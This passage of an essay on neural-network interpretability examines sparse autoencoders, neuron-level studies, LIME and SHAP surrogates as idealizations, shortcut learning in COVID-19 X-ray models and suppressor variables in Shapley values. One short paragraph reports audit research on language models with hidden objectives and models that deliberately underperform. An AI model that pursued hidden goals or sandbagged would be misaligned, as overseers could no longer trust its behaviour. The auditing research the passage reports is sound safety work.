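If the car unit does what the hypothesis implies, removing it should damage the network's performance on cars and leave most other pictures alone.

For several years this approach seemed unpromising because most individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

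If that is right, people have to untangle the combinations first. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the list of activations *a* from a large stock of directions *d*ₖ, using only a few at a time:

$$a\approx b+\sum_k f_k(a)\,d_k$$

Each *f*ₖ is the strength of one "feature", and *b* is a constant. In 2023, Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features in this way, and a human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

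But a sparse autoencoder is an approximation, so it raises the problem of faithfulness again. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the sparse autoencoders of the time into a single place in a language model usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq also argued that the usual way of reporting this loss in performance made it look small.

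In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped discover the car circuit, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's incomprehensible neurons mainly to flaws in its architecture, and says that weak research tools made the problem look worse. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

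Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In preliminary audits, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though with different tools and an older model. Much of the remaining irregularity seems to arise because a neuron's function expands by association during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

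Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rely less on such judgements in the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used a larger Qwen model, which passes each piece of text through only some of its sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those sub-networks, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and tested whether another model could use the descriptions to predict what the neurons do.

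The descriptions were good enough to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because random text seldom has anything to do with a neuron's subject, such as Colorado. In a harder test, a neuron was removed and replaced with a simulation based on its description. In the range where neurons fire strongly, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test measures faithfulness, and the result shows that the descriptions still miss a good deal. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

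Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by examining what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel. Its inputs alone make it look clearly polysemantic, and an automatic description of them did not mention John.

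Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally have something to do with the fact. So even if a person can interpret every neuron, they may still have many to interpret. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep for each piece of text if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

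Some researchers remain unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. That could be true even if most neurons have one main job, because a network, like Creel's long programs, can be obscure as a whole even if every part is clear. The new findings still matter to the debate over opacity because, if they hold up, the units of a large language model are much less mysterious than almost everyone thought in 2023, and the remaining difficulty is mainly how many units there are and how they combine.

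### Surrogates as idealizations

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that LIME's linear model can explain a deep network, because the two work quite differently. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such explanations "must be wrong", since a surrogate that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. The rationalization objection builds on this argument. Because a surrogate computes a different function from the model and sometimes gives different answers, critics compare its explanations to the reasons a person makes up after deciding on instinct. On this view, people who rely on surrogates only think they understand the model.

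*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) uses the same comparison to support post-hoc methods, because human experts can perform reliably even though they rationalise their judgements afterwards. That seems right, but experts' reliability is a reason to trust their judgements, and the objection was about the explanations they give for them.

The philosopher Will Fleisher has a better reply. Fleisher grants that surrogates differ from the models they explain and are imperfectly faithful to them, but points out that many scientific models have the same flaws and still help people understand things. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas molecules do not interact, yet learning it helps students understand gases. Deliberate falsehoods of this kind are called idealizations, and Fleisher identifies three ways in which they help, all of which apply to LIME. They make a model simple enough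 to follow, they show which factors make no difference by setting them to zero, and they let people concentrate on one pattern among many. When LIME greys out everything in a picture except a cat's face, for instance, it falsely represents the rest as having no influence, but a viewer can see at a glance which part mattered most.

Fleisher's argument defeats the rationalization objection in its general form. If a model were useless for understanding just because it differed from its object and was slightly inaccurate, much of physics and biology would be useless too. The argument does not settle whether any particular surrogate is a good idealization, and Fleisher concedes that the disagreements between LIME and SHAP are a reason for doubt.

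*SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) proposes a way to tell good idealizations from deceptive ones. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution contained a harmful simplification. To save computing time, its makers assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and they later removed the assumption. With the ideal gas law, by contrast, physicists can add terms for the interactions between molecules and calculate that these hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. They therefore know that the law distorts only what makes no difference, and they know when it will fail.

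Sullivan asks researchers to examine an explanation's purpose, the kind of idealization it uses, the rules for testing it, and how it is presented to users. Purpose matters because people want different things from an explanation. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change. An honest answer to that question can leave out the main reason for the rejection if the applicant can't change it, but an explanation meant to show how the model works has to include it.

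The rules are where LIME and SHAP do worst. Sullivan adapts them from the philosopher Michael Strevens, for whom an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. Where *X* is the full set of inputs and *I* is the set that the explanation treats as irrelevant, two of the rules are:

$$\text{Map:}\quad \forall x\;\; h(x)=g(x)$$

$$\text{Elimination:}\quad \forall\, Y\subset I\;\; h(X-Y)=h(X)$$

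Map requires the surrogate to give the same answer as the model for every input. Elimination requires that removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features does not change the model's decision. A third option requires only that a rule holds with a probability above some threshold.

LIME and SHAP fail Map. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which even the most faithful method only approached 85% agreement with the model, and LIME often did worse. But failing Map is weak evidence against them, because Map is too strict. The ideal gas law would also fail it, since the law gives wrong answers at high pressure. And a local surrogate like LIME's is not designed to match the model everywhere.

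Elimination is the better rule because it tests the explanation's actual claim. In 2024 Sullivan knew of no experiment that had carried it out, but took the attacks by Slack and colleagues as a sign that LIME and SHAP do not reliably satisfy it. That seems right, since the explanations left out the feature that decided the real cases. Elimination is hard to apply to inputs, though, because a network must receive some value for every pixel. "Removing" a pixel therefore means replacing its value, and the result can depend on the replacement.

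The ablation experiment by Tigges and colleagues comes close to an elimination test for the inside of a network. They removed the activations that supposedly didn't matter, and the predictions got only slightly worse. The experiment corresponds to the weaker, probabilistic kind of rule, because a small average rise in loss can still include a large effect on a few predictions.

Fleisher and Sullivan also differ about what an idealization may leave out. Fleisher allows it to omit factors that make a difference. Biologists who want to know why vampire bats share food sometimes assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which sets aside real influences to isolate the benefit of returning favours. Similarly, LIME can leave out a loan applicant's debts if only a very large change in them would affect the decision. Such an explanation could meet Fleisher's standard and still fail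 Elimination. The appropriate standard depends on whether the user is asking about small changes or about everything the decision depends on.

Sullivan suggests that LIME, SHAP and other methods might work better when used together, much as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. Attacks designed to fool LIME did not work against SHAP, although those designed for SHAP also affected LIME. But people would need a rule for combining conflicting explanations, and the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues lacked one.

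### Explanations that nobody can follow

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), by contrast, argue in *What is Interpretability?* that scientists can already explain what any neural network does, and that the difficulty lies in understanding the explanation. Their example is an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast tissue density. It agreed with expert radiologists in 77% of cases with four categories and 87% with two. To explain one classification, they would list all the network's weights and connections, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the most probable category is chosen. The classification can be calculated from this list.

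This has the form of what the philosopher Carl Hempel called a deductive-nomological explanation, in which a statement of the thing to be explained follows from laws and particular facts. Erasmus and colleagues argue that length cannot spoil such an explanation. If a result *x* follows from a law *L* and some facts *E*, then it also follows from *E* and any collection of more detailed laws that together imply *L*:

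$$L,E\vdash x\;\;\text{and}\;\;L_1,\dots,L_n\vdash L\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L_1,\dots,L_n,E\vdash x$$

They call this the indefeasibility thesis and also defend it for three other accounts of explanation, one statistical and two based on causes or mechanisms. Erasmus and Brunet later defended it against the objection that it fails when explaining means unifying many phenomena. Something can therefore be an explanation without anyone understanding it, as the list of weights is for the classification. On this view, what people usually call interpretability is the work of turning such an explanation into one that is easier to understand.

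Páez replies that the claim is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the prediction, whether or not anyone can describe it, and false if an explanation has to be a true description that somebody could give. Páez offers several arguments for this, of varying quality.

Anyone who has a neural network can look up the weights in its hidden layers, so the argument that nobody can verify them works only for people without access to the network. Those people can't work out from the training data which weights produced the output, because many different settings fit the data equally well.

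Another objection is that a list of weights contains no laws. Hempel required a law to be general, not a summary of particular facts, and a description of a trained network is a long series of statements about particular numbers. Páez seems right that a mammogram classifier is nothing like a law of nature. But the weights do determine an output for every possible image, including images that nobody has taken yet, and elsewhere in the same chapter Páez compares trained models to laws for this reason. Nobody disputes that the classification follows from the calculation, but whether the calculation counts as a scientific explanation depends on how strictly one takes the word "law".

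Páez also argues that networks have no real causal mechanism, because everything that happens in them is mathematical and talk of signals between neurons is only an analogy. The ablation experiments make this harder to maintain. Setting an activation to zero in a running program changes the output, so the activation is a cause of the output on a theory that defines causes by what happens under intervention. Páez in fact considers a theory based on counterfactuals more suitable for networks than those Erasmus and colleagues chose.

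Relevance is a more serious problem for the list of weights. Beisbart's condensed account of explanatory understanding requires an explanation that contains nothing irrelevant. If switching off more than nine tenths of the activations in the Qwen model's sub-networks hardly affects its predictions, then a complete list for that model contains a vast amount that makes almost no difference. Erasmus and colleagues would not be troubled by this, since they think irrelevant premises make an explanation worse but do not stop it from being an explanation. But then their thesis guarantees only that an explanation exists in a sense that would satisfy few of the people who ask for one.

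Páez would rather give up the word "explanation" and ask whether people understand the model well enough to use it. The test is whether they can predict what it will do in new cases or fix it when it goes wrong. For this purpose, a surrogate only has to be "true enough", a phrase Páez borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Páez prefers surrogates that cover the whole model, such as small decision trees, to explanations of single predictions, because a tree shows how the features work together.

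The evidence for this preference is mixed. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, which Páez cites, participants received advice from a computer system along with one of several kinds of explanation. General rules helped them identify the factor that decided the advice, while counterfactual examples did not. Neither helped them predict the system's advice in new situations, which is the ability Páez cares about most.

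## Why an accurate explanation of the model may not explain the target

Suppose post-hoc explanation methods had no flaws, and a medical team had a network that predicts a disease very well and an explanation that correctly describes what the network computes. The team would still have to determine whether the explanation is also true of the disease. Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not justify a claim about the target's structure, and that making the model more reliable or the explanation more faithful would not help.

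### What the two checks compare

Researchers check reliability by comparing the model *h* with the target's outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation *g* with *h*. If *D* is the set of cases they can test, the two scores have this form:

$$\text{reliability}=R\big(h(D),f(D)\big),\qquad \text{faithfulness}=F(g,h)$$

Neither measure includes the causes and mechanisms that produce the outcomes *f*(*D*). Two models could therefore get perfect scores on both measures although only one works like the target, and no rule for combining the scores could identify which one.

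Oh and Jin accept that a network's good record gives people a reason to believe its predictions, such as tomorrow's weather forecast, even if nobody knows why the network works. They object only to the further claim that a feature the network relies on is part of what produces the weather. A more detailed explanation would not support that claim either, because an account of the network's circuits contains more information than a saliency map but still describes only the network.

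They work through three cases, in which the model agrees with the target more and more widely.

### A shortcut that fails at new hospitals

A shortcut, or spurious signal, is a feature that helps a model predict an outcome in its training data but has no meaningful connection with that outcome. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups announced networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in a similar way to find out what such networks learn.

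Their first dataset drew its negative images from 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital, and its positive images from a collection of 408 that others had gathered from journal articles and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources was therefore also a difference between positive and negative images. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs could not be the only cause.

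DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps with a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the laterality markers, small labels that show the body's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

To check that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of these had a larger effect.

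The maps accurately showed what the network relied on, but they highlighted a marker in the same way as a cloudy lung. DeGrave and colleagues could tell which of the two was a sign of disease because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for. They concluded that hospitals should not use such networks without explainable AI. That seems reasonable, since the maps led them to the markers, but they needed medical knowledge to recognise that relying on the markers was a fault.

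### A shortcut that works everywhere

Some of the shortcuts depended on where the images came from, so testing at new hospitals exposed them. The position of the patient's body is harder to rule out as a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners raised the model's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 6.57. They also found similar differences in positioning between positive and negative images in both datasets, so some of the performance that remained at the new hospitals may have come from posture.

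Oh and Jin take this further and suppose that posture goes with the disease in every population anyone can test. Let *h*₁ be a network that detects the disease in the lungs and *h*₂ one that detects the posture. Then:

$$h_1(x)=h_2(x)\;\text{ for all }x\in D\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R\big(h_1(D),f(D)\big)=R\big(h_2(D),f(D)\big)$$

Adding another hospital to *D* would help only if posture and disease were not perfectly correlated there, and by assumption they always are. A single patient who was ill but positioned like a healthy person could settle the matter. Since researchers never encounter such a patient, they would have to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward where staff position everyone alike. Both require some knowledge of the target. For example, the person editing the image has to know which changes would add signs of the disease without altering the posture.

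This case is fairly favourable to explanations. Validation cannot distinguish *h*₁ from *h*₂, but a faithful explanation can, because it would show that *h*₁ relies on the lungs and *h*₂ on the shoulders. A radiologist would then reject *h*₂. However, someone who hoped to learn the signs of COVID-19 from the networks would have no reason to prefer either explanation.

### A perfect predictor that works differently

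In the last case, the model uses no shortcut and agrees with the target on every possible input. Oh and Jin point out that many different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. For example, the small network for the staircase light is right about every combination of switches, but it contains a unit that counts them, and the wiring has no such unit.

A scientist might by luck have a model that works like the target, and a faithful explanation of the model would then also be true of the target. Oh and Jin reply that the scientist would have the same evidence if the model worked differently, so the scientist's belief would be true by luck and would not be knowledge. This is an argument about justification. If Pritchard and Hills are right that luck can rule out knowledge without ruling out understanding, the scientist might still understand the target but would be unable to tell.

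The case is also less convincing for counterfactual dependencies, which Oh and Jin count as part of the structure. Suppose the staircase network learned from a record of people flipping the switches. Someone who studies the network can learn that flipping either switch in the staircase would change the lamp. A network trained on barometer readings would not support a similar conclusion about storms, because nobody moved the needle. So if scientists know the data came from people changing the inputs, they can learn from a perfect predictor what changing an input would do, but not the mechanism that connects the input to the outcome.

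### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues knew enough about X-rays to be suspicious of a highlighted marker. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who do not know what to look for. They used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They called a network spurious if adding the same signal to images from other classes switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. In a normal network, this happened less than 10% of the time.

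They then compared saliency maps on a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical. For tagged hand X-rays, the ideal map for a spurious network would highlight only the tag. The spurious networks' maps averaged 0.65 to 0.81 against this ideal, depending on the method, so a user who already suspected the tag could use them to confirm it. But the normal networks' maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61, although those networks ignored the tag. A user might therefore reject a good network. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur.

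An engineer who does not suspect a tag may only look at images without one. On such images, the similarity scores between the maps of spurious and normal networks were 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. By the researchers' rule of thumb, this is weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But the difference is of little use to an engineer who has only one network, and it does not suggest that a tag is the cause.

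The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants knew about the possible spurious signals. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. SmoothGrad is a saliency method that averages the slopes over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

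| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about the signals and used TCAV rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know the signal. SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower uninformed participants' median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3 while leaving the normal model at 4, which is slightly more encouraging. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would be unlikely to withdraw a network because its engineers were neutral about it.

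Later tests have had mixed results. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare different kinds of explanation at this task, and its full title suggests that some "may be effective". In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked participants which of five attributes a network used to tell two kinds of imaginary animal apart. Participants who saw only pictures sorted by the network's output gave correct answers 80.8% of the time. Those who saw counterfactual pictures, which show how an animal would have to change for the network to change its answer, were correct 84.5% of the time, which was not a significant improvement. Those who saw automatically discovered concepts were correct only about 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

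The counterfactual pictures did help people notice that the network used the animals' colour (82.3% against 59.2%). They also misled some participants about the background, which changed slightly from picture to picture although the network hardly used it. These participants had an advantage over Adebayo's participants because they knew which five attributes to consider.

Experts with more tools can do better. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered a language model's hidden objective without knowing it beforehand. In another experiment, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

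Some newer methods do not need a list of suspected shortcuts, but they use other knowledge of the target. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, covered parts of chest X-rays and found that networks trained on full images did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. This held for all five conditions they tested. Nobody had to guess what the networks were using, but somebody had to know that the lungs matter. (The lungs are not all that matters. An enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, is visible outside them.)

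*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text. A language model reads examples and proposes patterns that are common but should be irrelevant to the task. The program checks whether each pattern is associated with a particular answer in the data, then removes it from some sentences without changing their meaning and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, for instance, the word "never" is more common in contradictions. The method confirmed that the classifier BERT used nine of ten such patterns and that RoBERTa, another classifier, used six. This is good evidence that people need not know a shortcut in advance. However, the judgement that a pattern is irrelevant comes from what the language model has already learned about language, not from the explanation of the classifier.

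Correcting a shortcut often requires outside knowledge too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that correction methods based on explanations generally outperformed other methods. But many methods need someone to label which images contain the shortcut, and an automatic labeling tool had difficulty with complex features and very small groups.

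The most direct test of the step from explaining a model to explaining its target is *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026). Liu and Yang trained models on data from a large stroke trial to predict whether patients would die or become dependent on others. They planted a flaw in 24 of 32 models and let GPT-6 Astra examine each model three times by querying its predictions. Its descriptions were highly faithful, accounting on average for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. However, the prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a script written to detect the flaws found all 24.

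They also had GPT-6 Astra list every relationship in the models that would be unexpected from medical knowledge. It found 601 in the eight models without a planted flaw, and the researchers checked these on patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. A conventional statistical search of the training data did better, at 28%, but it listed fewer relationships and included only its strongest candidates. After the researchers discarded relationships that failed a check on the training data, the two methods were about equal, at 33% and 30%.

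Most of what GPT-6 Astra read out of the models was noise. This differs somewhat from the case Oh and Jin imagine, because the models were only moderately reliable. They ranked a patient with a bad outcome above one with a good outcome about 79% of the time. But Liu and Yang's test was lenient. A relationship passed if it had the right direction and was statistically significant in the later patients, which does not show that one thing causes the other.

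### Building knowledge into the model

One reply to Oh and Jin is that engineers could allow only models that share the target's structure. If they know what causes a disease and how the causes are connected, they can design a network whose parts are connected in the same way. A faithful explanation of this network would then also describe the disease.

Oh and Jin grant this, but they point out that the engineers' causal assumptions are themselves claims about the target. The constraint supplies the missing premise before training instead of afterwards. The constraint also works only at the level of detail the engineers specify. They may fix the model's steps and their order, but the model can still carry out each step in a way that has no counterpart in the target. If they fixed every detail, the model would have nothing left to learn from the data.

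Constraints can still lead to new knowledge of the target. Someone who assumes that a weight on a spring obeys the equation for a damped oscillator can fit γ to data on its motion and learn how strong the friction is. This knowledge depends on the assumption, as Oh and Jin would expect, since a good fit alone would not show that γ represents friction. But partial knowledge of a target can be enough to learn more about it from a model, which is the idea behind architectures based on scientific theory.

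### What explanations can still contribute

Oh had been more optimistic in 2024. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* argues that scientists can gain what Oh calls "mediated understanding" by combining a model's behaviour and a method of interpreting it with knowledge of the field and empirical tests. They draw a hypothesis from an explanation, test it, and use the result to help decide what to look for in the model next. The explanation may be a simplification as long as they are open about its limits. Oh calls this "bounded factivity".

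The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. They trained networks on images of pancreas tissue stained to show particular cell types, then used several explanation methods to identify what the networks relied on. Research on the disease had concentrated on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best network relied more on two other types of hormone-producing cell and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells.

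Klein and colleagues then measured the distances in the tissue. The islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells, even after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index. This suggests that chemical signals from the fat cells might affect the islets.

The measurements are evidence about the pancreas whether or not the network is right. They support the claim that the distances differ, but not yet that fat cells harm the islets, since the disease could also change the surrounding tissue. The result about beta cells is weaker still, because a poor predictor of a disease can be an important cause of it. If everyone in a study had the same damage to their beta cells, the damage would not help a network tell them apart. Oh's paper calls the findings "genuine contributions" to understanding how the disease develops, which seems premature for a hypothesis that still needs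 to be tested by experiment. The paper acknowledges that it relies on a single case study.

Oh and Jin later keep the more modest part of this defence. They argue that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest a how-possibly explanation of the target, or contribute to objectual understanding by revealing which things tend to occur together, but cannot by itself show how the target actually works. They add that even a how-possibly explanation needs outside support. For instance, the COVID-19 networks' reliance on laterality markers does not suggest a serious hypothesis about the disease, but people know this only because they know what the markers are. The support can come from existing theory, from similar systems that scientists already understand, or from experiments on the target.

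### Does the argument prove too much?

All scientific models need outside evidence. Schelling's checkerboard could not show why any real city was segregated, and Balmer's formula fitted the hydrogen spectrum for decades before anyone could explain why it worked. If Oh and Jin's argument shows only that accurate predictions do not establish a mechanism, it applies to these models as much as to neural networks.

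It does apply to them, but this is not much of an objection, because Oh and Jin claim only that two particular checks are not enough, not that learned models can never reveal a mechanism. It is less clear how many scientists need this warning. They cite more than twenty studies, in fields from neuroscience to economics, that use explanations to gain insight into a target, but they don't show that any of these studies relied on the two checks alone. Oh and Jin even say that scientists would not normally publish a claim about a mechanism on that basis.

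Part of their reasoning does prove too much. They argue that reliability and faithfulness cannot justify a belief about structure because a scientist could have both and still be wrong. By that standard, a positive medical test could never justify a diagnosis, since healthy people sometimes test positive as well. What matters is how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true. Let *S* be the claim that the target has the structure described by the explanation, and let *E* be the evidence that the model is reliable and the explanation faithful. Then:

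$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(\neg S\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid\neg S)}\cdot\frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)}$$

If a model is just as likely to predict well with the wrong structure as with the right one, the middle fraction is 1, and good predictions are no evidence that the structure is right. The fraction is usually somewhat greater than 1. The COVID-19 networks failed at new hospitals, which was a sign that they had not learned to recognise the disease, so success there would have been some evidence that they had. Reliability under varied conditions can therefore support a claim about structure without establishing it. Oh and Jin, following Sullivan, think that learned models usually predict well through structures unlike those of their targets. If so, the fraction is usually close to 1, and the support is weak.

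Learned models also start with less outside evidence than conventional ones. Meteorologists can write a simulation using equations already tested in very different systems, whereas someone explaining a trained network may have a list of features that nobody has tested elsewhere. Radiologists could dismiss the laterality markers at once because they knew a lot about chest X-rays. Researchers explaining the deep patient network's predictions of schizophrenia would find it harder to tell a cause from a shortcut, because they know little about what causes the illness.

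## What explanation methods can measure about the target

Scientists do not always need to know causes. A doctor may only want to know which measurements tend to occur with a disease, and an explanation method can sometimes estimate that. These associations are properties of the data distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which inputs and outcomes occur together in the target. But many popular methods measure something else, even if the model is perfect and short enough to read.

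### One prediction, several correct scores

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to determine whether their blood pressure is unusual.

To put numbers on this, let *z* be the severity of the disease and *d* the usual effect of the patient's age on blood pressure, both as deviations from the average. The model receives the blood pressure *x*₁ and the age effect *x*₂, and has to predict the severity *y*:

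$$y=z,\qquad x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

*z* and *d* are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. The model *h*(*x*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂ is right about every patient. A reader could take its weight of −1 for *x*₂ to mean that older people are less ill, but age on its own carries no information about this disease. The model subtracts *x*₂ only to remove the effect of age from the blood pressure. Statisticians call an input like *x*₂ a suppressor, because it improves the prediction without being predictive itself.

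For a patient with *z* = 2 and *d* = 3, the inputs are 5 and 3, and the model correctly predicts 2. To divide this prediction between the inputs with Shapley values, someone has to decide how the inputs still unknown at each step should vary.

One option is to let them vary as they do in the whole population, whatever the known inputs are. This breaks the dependence between blood pressure and age, and the results are called interventional Shapley values. For a linear model with weights β and average inputs μ, they are simply:

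$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

This gives 5 for blood pressure and −3 for age.

Conditional Shapley values keep the dependence. Unknown inputs vary only as they do among patients who share the known values. If *z* and *d* are normally distributed, patients with a blood pressure of 5 have an average severity of 2.5, since on average half of the excess comes from the disease and half from age. Knowing only the age leaves the expected severity at 0. The scores are therefore:

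$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2.5-0)+\tfrac12(2-0)=2.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(2-2.5)=-0.25$$

Both pairs of scores add up to 2, and neither contains a mistake. They answer different questions, and a doctor might have others:

| Question about this patient or population | Blood pressure | Age effect |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the output change if this input goes from its average to its actual value and the other input stays fixed? | 5 | −3 |
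| How much does learning this input change the expected output, averaged over both orders? | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| What is the expected severity, given this input alone? | 2.5 | 0 |
| What share of the variation in severity does this input account for, averaged over both orders? | 75% | 25% |
| How much would the severity change if someone changed this quantity by one unit? | 0 | 0 |

The shares of variation come from another use of Shapley's rule, which *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes. Here the value of a set of inputs is the best predictive performance that any model in a given class can achieve with them. Blood pressure alone accounts for 50% of the variation in severity, age alone for none, and the two together for all of it. Age therefore adds 0 on its own and 50% when combined with blood pressure, and its share is the average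 of the two, 25%. This share does not depend on the model *h*, so it is a fact about the data, and it shows that age helps predict the disease once blood pressure is known.

The zeros in the last row come instead from what the example assumes about the patients, which nobody could calculate from the model. The disease raises blood pressure, but blood pressure does not affect the disease, so a drug that lowers blood pressure would leave the disease unchanged.

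### Suppressors and the meaning of "important"

Haufe and others pointed out in 2014 that the weights of linear models can be misleading in this way. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes newer methods on a similar problem with two inputs. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and both kinds of Shapley value all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Keeping only the top-ranked inputs does not help, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input.

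Oddly, the conditional Shapley value for age in the blood pressure example also depends on the blood pressure, since it equals *x*₁/4 − *x*₂/2. A patient of the same age with a severity of 4 would get +0.25 for age instead of −0.25, although their age is just as uninformative.

Faithfulness tests do not reveal any of this. Removing age makes the predictions worse, so a method that highlights age passes, as it should, since the model uses age. But it would be a mistake to conclude that age is associated with the disease.

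Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a further requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives an input a non-zero score only when that input is statistically associated with the outcome:

$$e_j\neq 0\;\Rightarrow\; x_j\not\perp y$$

They argue that methods without it cannot reliably support scientific discovery and are hard to use for checking a model. For example, if a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be exploiting a link between sex and job performance, or removing the influence of sex from another input. One cannot tell which from the score alone. Simple models have the same problem, as *x*₁ − *x*₂ shows, so replacing a neural network with a readable formula would not solve it.

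Some methods do give suppressors a score of zero, by using the data as well as the model. The Pattern method scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, this covariance is the variance of *z* for blood pressure and zero for age. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extended the idea to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from a local surrogate such as LIME's and measures how each input varies with the surrogate's output among similar cases in the training data. They tested it on artificial images in which they knew which pixels belonged to the relevant shapes and which were background noise, and it consistently did better than the comparison methods.

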